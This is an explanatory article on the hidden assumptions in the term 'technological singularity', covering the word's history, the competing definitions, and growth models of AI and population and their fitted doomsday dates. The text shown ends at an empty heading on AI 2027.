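# Hidden assumptions in the term "technological singularity" in AI forecasting

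## What the word means in mathematics and physics, and how it reached technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so deeply that familiar ways of living and thinking no longer apply. Most accounts place it in the twenty-first century and tie it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at most intellectual tasks. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and people still use the term when forecasting AI.

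People who use the term "technological singularity" in AI forecasting mean different things by it. Some mean the arrival of superintelligence, others a period of very fast technical change, and others the limit of what anyone can predict. The word "singularity" already had exact meanings in mathematics and physics, and parts of those meanings carried over when people applied it to technology. This makes the term likely to carry hidden assumptions, which are claims that enter a debate through a word, metaphor or definition without anyone arguing for them.

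### The mathematical and physical senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being finite or well defined. For example, the function 1/(1 − t) equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9, and 100 at t = 0.99. As t approaches 1 from below, the function grows past any number you could name. At t = 1 the formula becomes 1/0, which has no value.

The function is undefined only at that point. At t = 2 it equals −1, so the mathematical sense of the word does not imply that what lies beyond a singularity is unknowable. Fast growth alone does not produce a singularity either. The exponential function 2^t doubles with every unit of t, but it is finite at every t.

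The physical sense comes from black holes. Popular writing often confuses the singularity with the event horizon. The singularity is at the centre, where, according to general relativity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon surrounds the singularity at a distance and is the boundary within which nothing, not even light, can escape. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, imagined an observer who follows collapsing matter inwards, crosses the horizon, and is crushed to indefinitely high density a finite time later. Someone who stays outside receives no signal from beyond the horizon.

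So the infinity occurs at the black hole's singularity, which is separate from the horizon that prevents people from seeing inside. The horizon hides the interior only from people who remain outside.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

Later writers usually cite one sentence in an obituary as the first use of the word for technology. In *John von Neumann*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, and the sentence after it is about his sense of humour. Nothing in the obituary indicates that either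 man was talking about intelligent machines.

It is unclear whether von Neumann or Ulam chose the word. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark about science, but not around the sentence on the singularity. That sentence was already in the draft Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, which survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Ulam described the draft as hasty and uncorrected.

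Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. It grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks to zero as z approaches from the negative side. Read this way, the phrase suggests erratic behaviour more than runaway growth. But Ulam may have used "essential" just to mean "fundamental", and one sentence is too little evidence to tell.

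Later writers have been less cautious. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) writes that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity, and elsewhere treats the words Ulam reported as von Neumann's canonical definition. Ulam was giving an impression from a conversation, and "forecasted the arrival" omits his qualifier, "appearance of approaching."

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, another supposed founder, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". He did not use the word "singularity", but later writers applied it to his argument.

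The modern usage comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The entry also includes his later recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists the *Omni* piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

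In *Omni*, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The image combines two separate features of a black hole, the infinite density at its centre and the horizon that blocks an outsider's view. A reader can therefore take from it both an infinity and a limit on knowledge, though Vinge meant only the limit. He later said that nothing in his version becomes infinite.

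Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he named four routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal technical progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In the same few paragraphs, he also describes the singularity as a runaway beyond control and as the point where existing models fail. These are separate claims, because superhuman intelligence could arrive without either being true.

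The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He used it to mean more a period than a moment, when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life and people merge with their machines. He based this on a "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technological progress speeds itself up. By 2012, definitions varied enough that a blog post, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), collected them.

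### Attempts to sort the meanings

The confusion was already plain in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion on a mailing list followed.

The most useful comment for present purposes came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it appears in *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by Brin and colleagues. Bostrom found at least three distinct things under the one name:

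- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

He thought Vinge believed all three, but he could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. He had particular doubts about Unpredictability. A year earlier, in the mailing-list message *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had pointed out that a singularity defined by the failure of prediction depends on the observer. It would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however violent the change. He proposed calling that sense "the horizon", which is also more accurate as physics.

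Vinge's answer was narrower than his essay. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances. The second claim is much weaker than Bostrom's Unpredictability. Verticality is missing, and Vinge's list of scenarios included a gradual "soft takeoff" as well as a sudden "hard" one. Hanson, the organiser, was disappointed, and complained in his reply that the word now seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast the changes would come, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

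Nine years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted people rather than claims, describing three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around his writing, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The core claim of Accelerating Change, in Yudkowsky's account, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which would make it possible to forecast when new technologies will arrive. The strong claim is hard to reconcile with the Event Horizon school, which holds that human forecasters cannot follow events once smarter minds are driving them. Two people can therefore both "believe in the singularity" and disagree about whether anyone can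 forecast what comes after it.

The fullest list is from the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. In 2010 Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. This is Kurzweil's sense.
- Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
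- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as in Good's argument.
- Emergence of superintelligence: technology produces minds smarter than human ones.
- Prediction horizon: fast change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to forecast from present knowledge. Sandberg credits Vinge with this one.
- Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example with posthumans or AIs succeeding humanity.
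- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics.
- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time. Few people, if any, find this plausible.

Only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense. An inflexion point marks the start of a slowdown, which is close to the opposite of what most people now mean by the word. Yet a graph of progress up to the present day could look the same whether an inflexion point or endless acceleration lies ahead. Sandberg adds that the change might be local or global and might run on the timescale of computers or of history, and that writers disagree about whether the event or the long trend is what matters.

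### How a definition hides an assumption

Suppose a forecaster defines the singularity as Bostrom's three claims together, then shows an audience a graph of computing speed rising along a steady curve. The graph is relevant to Verticality. It is relevant to Superintelligence only if more computing speed also yields more intelligence, which is a separate premise, and it provides almost no evidence about Unpredictability. But because one word covers all three claims, people who accept the graph may think it supports all of them, including the claim that nobody can predict what comes after the singularity.

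Vinge himself was more careful than this. In 1993 he based his expectation of a singularity largely on hardware trends, but he also described a future with very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "wakes up" and the singularity never comes. Readers could therefore see, and reject, the premise that powerful enough hardware would lead to a machine that wakes up. That premise is easy to miss when people reduce the argument to the word "singularity" and a curve.

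If a forecaster gives each of the three bundled claims a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all three hold depends on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. It could be as high as 70 per cent if the claims are either all true or all false, and as low as 10 per cent if they tend to exclude one another. A forecaster who reports "70 per cent for the singularity" has therefore assumed something about how the claims are related, probably without noticing.

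The same mistake also works against believers. Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so ignore the whole subject as unphysical. That objection may be fair against infinite progress, but it doesn't apply to the emergence of superintelligence.

In 1998, Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence turn out to be true but Unpredictability does not, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had misdescribed. He called this a purely verbal question, and both answers do describe the same events. But the answer affects how forecasts are scored. A prediction of "the singularity by 2045" would count as a hit on one answer and a miss on the other, and the forecaster could choose between them afterwards.

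Like Vinge, Bostrom leaned toward defining a singularity mainly by superintelligence. He thought that molecular manufacturing without superintelligence would make progress very fast by the standards of the time but would not amount to a singularity, while superintelligence without molecular manufacturing might. This is a choice about usage, and other authors have chosen differently.

### Whether a common core settles the matter

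In a 2016 report, Eden argues that, despite their differences, all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. If so, this answers Bostrom's question, because an event that lacked any of the three would not be a singularity. Eden applies this test in counting the physicist Eric Chaisson among the critics. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier leaps in complexity.

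The proposal excludes the inflexion point and what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Machines eventually overtake people in that case, but without any acceleration. Many people would still call it a singularity, so the core is partly a decision about how to use the word. That decision has also changed, since an earlier definition by Eden and colleagues left out superintelligence on the grounds that the rest of the definition implied it.

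Each of the three features is also loosely defined. Acceleration needs a quantity that accelerates, and the accounts Eden surveys variously use intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, and even the rate at which energy flows through a gram of matter. One of these could speed up while another stalled. Discontinuity covers changes that take anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a change that takes decades may follow a smooth curve. Eden distinguishes the singularity from the event horizon in physics, but then uses the horizon to explain discontinuity, as a point past which people cannot foresee events. This explanation reintroduces Unpredictability as part of discontinuity.

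Superintelligence is the loosest of the three features, as Eden admits. It may mean machines that surpass people, or people who enhance themselves until they surpass their ancestors. Eden associates the machine version with one of the greatest threats to human existence and the human version with humanity's greatest triumph, and concludes that "the singularity is an ambiguous term". A forecaster who starts from these core features still has to specify which quantity is meant, how abrupt the break is, and whose intelligence is involved. Otherwise, two people can agree on all three features and still expect quite different futures.

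Bostrom eventually gave up on the word. At the start of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, he says the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people call "the singularity".

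## Infinite growth in finite time

In the strictest sense, a technological singularity is a date before which some quantity, such as machine intelligence or computing power, passes every finite level. Sandberg called this "infinite progress". Few people expect it to happen, but many models of AI progress contain such a date.

A few authors define the singularity as infinite growth in finite time. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The strong version avoids arguments about where to set the threshold, because a quantity that approaches infinity passes every finite threshold. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar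 and Anbarjafari, 2025) also treats an AI singularity as capability that becomes infinite by a finite date, and looks for measurable conditions that would produce it or rule it out.

### The growth equation

Most of these models build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that grows, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A changes. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A speeds up further growth. Doubling A leaves the rate unchanged if p = 0, doubles it if p = 1, and quadruples it if p = 2.

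Writing A₀ for the value of A at t = 0, the solutions are:

- **p below 1:** A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)). A grows roughly as a power of time, along a straight line for p = 0 and with the square of time for p = ½. It has no upper limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.
- **p equal to 1:** A(t) = A₀e^(kt). This is exponential growth, at a constant percentage rate.
- **p above 1:** A(t) = 1/[A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(1/(p−1)). The expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at the date T = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k), and there A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

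The table compares an exponential (p = 1) with a hyperbola (p = 2). Both start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a month.

| Month | Exponential, e^(0.1t) | Hyperbola, 10/(10 − t) | Hyperbola's growth rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 1,000% |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 | 10,000% |
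| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | no finite value |

After two months the curves are about 2 per cent apart, a gap that measurement noise would easily hide. The hyperbola then reaches 1,000 just before month 10, while the exponential takes 69 months. The exponential always takes 6.9 months to double. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 10 months in total.

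Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but that date may be far off. With p = 1.001 and the same start, it is 10,000 months away, or about 833 years.

The choice of p can therefore decide the conclusion before anyone looks at evidence. In Kendiukhov's basic model, human engineers first improve AI at a steady exponential rate. Once AI matches the engineers, it takes over the design work, and from then on p = 2. Kendiukhov's example uses processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a stand-in for AI and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. AI catches up after about 10 years and becomes infinite 2.2 years after that. The paper also shows that AI never becomes infinite if growth depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Both versions are consistent with an exponential trend while people do the designing, so present growth can't settle which is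 right.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation above, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result comes from the choice of equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

Ord replaces kA^p with any function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb to infinity. When A is rising at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up the time for every small gain, from the starting level to infinity, gives

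T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite at that date; otherwise, A can rise forever without reaching a singularity. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay positive as A rises, or A would stall. Anbar Jafari and colleagues call this test the Osgood condition. It is older than the AI literature. The economist Robert Solow put it in a footnote about economic growth in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), where he distinguished a quantity that will eventually exceed any bound from one that will exceed any stated bound "before Christmas".

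For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total time A takes to grow to infinity is 1, so there is a singularity at t = 1. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level is the logarithm of that level, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The standard equation leaves out the case f(A) = A log A, which grows faster than A, so the percentage growth rate of A keeps rising. But the time needed to reach a given level grows as the logarithm of its logarithm, which also has no upper limit, so there is still no singularity.

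The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), an exponential inside an exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series is infinite, whereas the hyperbola's series of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 2.

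A small change in a growth equation can determine whether a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg reports two examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If A grows at the rate A(1 + log A), it follows a double exponential and stays finite at any finite time. If the rate is instead A(1 + (log A)²), A starting from 1 becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

A growth rate proportional to A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Ord offers this example but thinks landing so close to the boundary would take luck, because a small drag on research, such as ideas becoming harder to find, would push growth back below it.

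Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. In Moravec's simplest model, computers get exponentially faster as knowledge grows, and knowledge grows at the speed of the computers, so knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil saw no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. He argued that the internet's value to each user would rise only logarithmically with the number of users, so a network of n people would have a total value of n log n. He also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil, who did more than any other writer to popularise the singularity, therefore expected double-exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

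That conclusion also depends on a modelling choice. In the model behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, computing resources grow exponentially on a fixed schedule, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg saw no reason why more knowledge would leave those resources unaffected, and thought that any positive feedback between them would bring the singularity back. By Ord's test that is slightly too strong, because feedback that grew only as the logarithm of knowledge would not be enough, although feedback that grew as any positive power of knowledge, however small, would bring it back.

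Many others claim less than Kurzweil did. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. He defines the singularity that way too, and argues that even runaway exponential growth is improbable. A proof that infinite intelligence is impossible would not refute the claim he disputes.

### Why the length of each round matters

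So far we have assumed that A grows smoothly, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But someone has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

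If A grows in separate rounds, the equation becomes A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where n counts the rounds. With f(A) = A² again and a starting value of 1, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. If each round takes one unit of time, A is 2 at t = 1, when the smooth version becomes infinite.

The numbers still grow very fast, but they never become infinite, whatever the function f is. Each round adds a finite amount, and only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, even one second. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", and a singularity is possible only if it shrinks towards zero.

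A model from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, shows how that might happen. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the AI researchers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

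2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After 4 years there have been infinitely many doublings. But the tenth doubling takes only 34 hours and the twentieth only two minutes, and within that time someone has to design, manufacture and install faster chips. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would still take just under 4 years, and the rest would come once a month. Computing speed would then rise 4,096-fold every year, which is very fast but still only exponential growth.

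Solomonoff's own, more detailed model assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and faster as spending on AI adds artificial computer scientists. He calculated that if a year's spending, at starting prices, bought as much AI capacity as the whole human computer science community has, the combined community of people and machines would become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that in science one usually indicates that the equations are breaking down, but he thought a hundredfold increase in about 11 years very likely.

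Ord turns the role of generation time into a theorem. When A grows in separate rounds, it has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the second fails, A never passes some ceiling, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

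Both conditions must hold. In Walsh's example, the condition on gains fails because each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Faster generations would only bring it to that limit sooner.

Ord also gives two cases in which the strict sense of "singularity" doesn't match anything people would care about, because the case that grows far more slowly at first is the one with a singularity. In the first case, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within about 2.1 units of time. There is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In the second case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This has a singularity about 100 units of time after the start, although A has risen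 by only about 14 after a million rounds.

The theorem leaves open whether real generation times can approach zero, and Ord thinks this very unlikely. Feedback loops in AI development take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for better training, and seconds for changes to the software around a finished model. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed fixed. Ord's judgement is about engineering, but it is cautious because it requires only that generation times have some minimum above zero.

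If rounds have a minimum length, and each one improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, he expects a much steeper exponential, which levels off as A nears some ceiling. These limits don't make rapid AI progress safe. If AI only sped research up tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

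### Growth that only looks explosive

Growth rates can rise indefinitely without producing a singularity, although rising rates are easily mistaken for a sign of one. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Under the standard equation this growth would have to be hyperbolic, because the equation allows only exponential growth, slower growth, or growth that reaches infinity in finite time. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure never becomes infinite. It is about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two. Ord's smooth version of the curve, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, is finite at every t.

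The hyperbola in the table above has growth rates of 10, 11, 12.5 and 14 per cent at the start of its first four months. These rise more slowly than the rates in Ord's series, yet the hyperbola becomes infinite in month 10. A curve is a hyperbola if one divided by its growth rate falls in a straight line to zero. In Ord's series, that figure goes 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2, falling by less each time.

Even a perfectly straight line would be evidence only about the range measured. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and weak growth over one range can be offset by strong growth over another. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. The same problem affects forecasts that extrapolate a date from a curve fitted to past data.

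### The objection that infinities are unphysical

Many people reject these models because nothing real becomes infinite. Economists have long made this complaint, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists infinite output in finite time among the standard objections to models of explosive growth. Anbar Jafari and colleagues make the same point about AI, although their definition of a singularity requires an infinity. They show that capability cannot become infinite in finite time if physical limits cap the rate of improvement tightly enough. These limits include computers' power and bandwidth, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

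The premise is hard to dispute, at least for quantities such as computing power. (Some measures can become infinite harmlessly, such as the average time between failures of a machine that never fails.) The inference from "A cannot become infinite" to "the model is useless" is weaker. Sandberg describes how the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen made it. They called a model of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and was never zero at any finite date in the past. In the growth equation, an exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only exponential growth remains. Sandberg replies that this assumes the equation holds for all time, which is a strong assumption for such a simple model. The result is also awkward because it requires an exponent of exactly 1. Solow, writing about capital, thought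 you would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect returns that produce that value.

Sandberg and Ord both answer that a model can fit well over a long range before it fails. Biologists use exponentials for the early stages of an animal population's growth, even though exponential growth cannot go on for ever. Physicists use general relativity despite the infinities it gives inside black holes. If growth followed the hyperbola in the table until A reached 1,000 and then stopped, the hyperbola would have been right for 9.99 of its 10 months, while A rose a thousandfold. A forecaster who had rejected it as unphysical and used the exponential would have expected A to reach 2.7.

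This reply defends the model by giving up the singularity. If the curve will fail before it reaches infinity, T is only the date by which the model must have stopped working, not a prediction that something will happen then. Some authors read more into T. Kendiukhov, for example, accepts that AI cannot reach an infinite level but follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in treating a mathematical singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. But the mathematics shows only that growth must leave the curve before T, after which it might enter a new regime or just level off.

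Anyone who argues for or against a singularity of this kind therefore has to state which quantity they mean, what curve it follows, and over what range the curve is supposed to hold. The range matters because it can make the infinity nearly irrelevant. The hyperbola reaches a thousandfold rise in month 10. Ord's series, which never becomes infinite, reaches it in month 14, and the exponential takes almost six years. Over that range, a singularity shortens the time needed by about four months, while faster-than-exponential growth shortens it by nearly five years.

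## Dates that come from the choice of curve

Every hyperbola fitted to growing data reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data affect only when that date falls. Forecasters have produced such dates for world population, economic output and AI. In each case, the existence of a date came from the choice of curve, though readers may have attributed it to the data.

### A doomsday for world population

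In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* that named the day on which world population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of past population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted world population to the curve N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The paper argues that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with A as population, this curve has an exponent p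 of about 2.

The curve fitted the estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years. That margin is valid only if the curve is right. Every curve in the family they fitted becomes infinite at some date, so no record of a growing population could have led them to conclude that there was no such date. Steady exponential growth would have pushed the best-fitting date further and further away. The S-shaped logistic curve that demographers often used always levels off, so it could not have produced such a date for any population.

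The table compares the formula, at the start of each year, with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that this was still true in 1994 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The curve overtook the population soon afterwards. By 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times the actual population, and 13 November 2026 passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

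The growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half (Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). From about 1980, the formula required faster growth than the world had ever had. Someone checking the growth rate could have seen the problem about fifteen years earlier than someone checking only the total.

*End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, criticizes the model for leaving out finite resources. That is a real omission, but it does not explain when growth slowed. Growth slowed because women chose to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for. In most of the world, this happened while living standards were rising.

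Von Foerster may not have minded being wrong. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to the problem. Von Foerster's article called for a deliberate cut in birth rates. Read as a warning about what would happen if an old pattern continued, it remains valid after the date passes, although the pattern was already close to ending.

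### World output, with chance included

Roodman returned to the problem with a better statistical method and a different quantity, gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. In simplified form it is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

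Here y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a constant drift, such as the gradual loss of knowledge or equipment. B sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy and corresponds to p − 1 in the growth equation. Without the shocks and the drift, output would therefore grow exponentially if B were zero and reach infinity at a finite date if B were above zero.

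The shocks in Roodman's model stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Their effects persist, so inventing the wheel a thousand years earlier would bring forward everything built on it. In 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

Roodman had hoped that including chance in his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but the model still made it almost certain. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinity was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

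This model was more open to correction by the data than von Foerster's. B could have come out at zero, meaning no acceleration, but the estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the acceleration was a finding, given the data. The infinity still depended heavily on the formula, which cannot produce a double exponential. Roodman describes an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology grow that way and so stay finite, but the 2047 estimate does not account for that possibility.

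When applied to population data up to 2019, the same method gave a median date of 2175 for infinite population, about a century and a half later than von Foerster's date. The model produced this date even though population growth had been slowing for fifty years.

The model also underestimated growth in the nineteenth century, and since 1960 growth has not sped up as much as it predicted. Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or collapse. Adding the depletion of natural resources to a related model made output crash instead of explode.

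### How good are the ancient numbers?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) questions the data behind the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer's influential version of that claim used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel found little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump in the growth rate around that time fits the data at least as well, and it doesn't imply a date when the economy would become infinite.

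Roodman had tested how errors in the ancient figures would affect the median date. Lowering the figures, with larger adjustments for older ones, moved the date only to 2050, and raising them in the same way moved it only to 2043. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so the early economy still accelerates. The test therefore cannot resolve Garfinkel's doubt about whether the early economy accelerated at all.

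The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show much. A 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for 1 CE would be enough to invalidate the comparison with earlier growth. But he thought that the more reliable data since 1500 clearly show continuous acceleration, and that a series of separate exponentials fits them badly despite having more adjustable parameters.

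Roodman's main objection in replying to Garfinkel is that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman also objects that nobody can say which curve fits better without first stating how the errors should behave, since a loose enough error term lets any curve fit. Still, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past, in which case the long record contains no date for a singularity.

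### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

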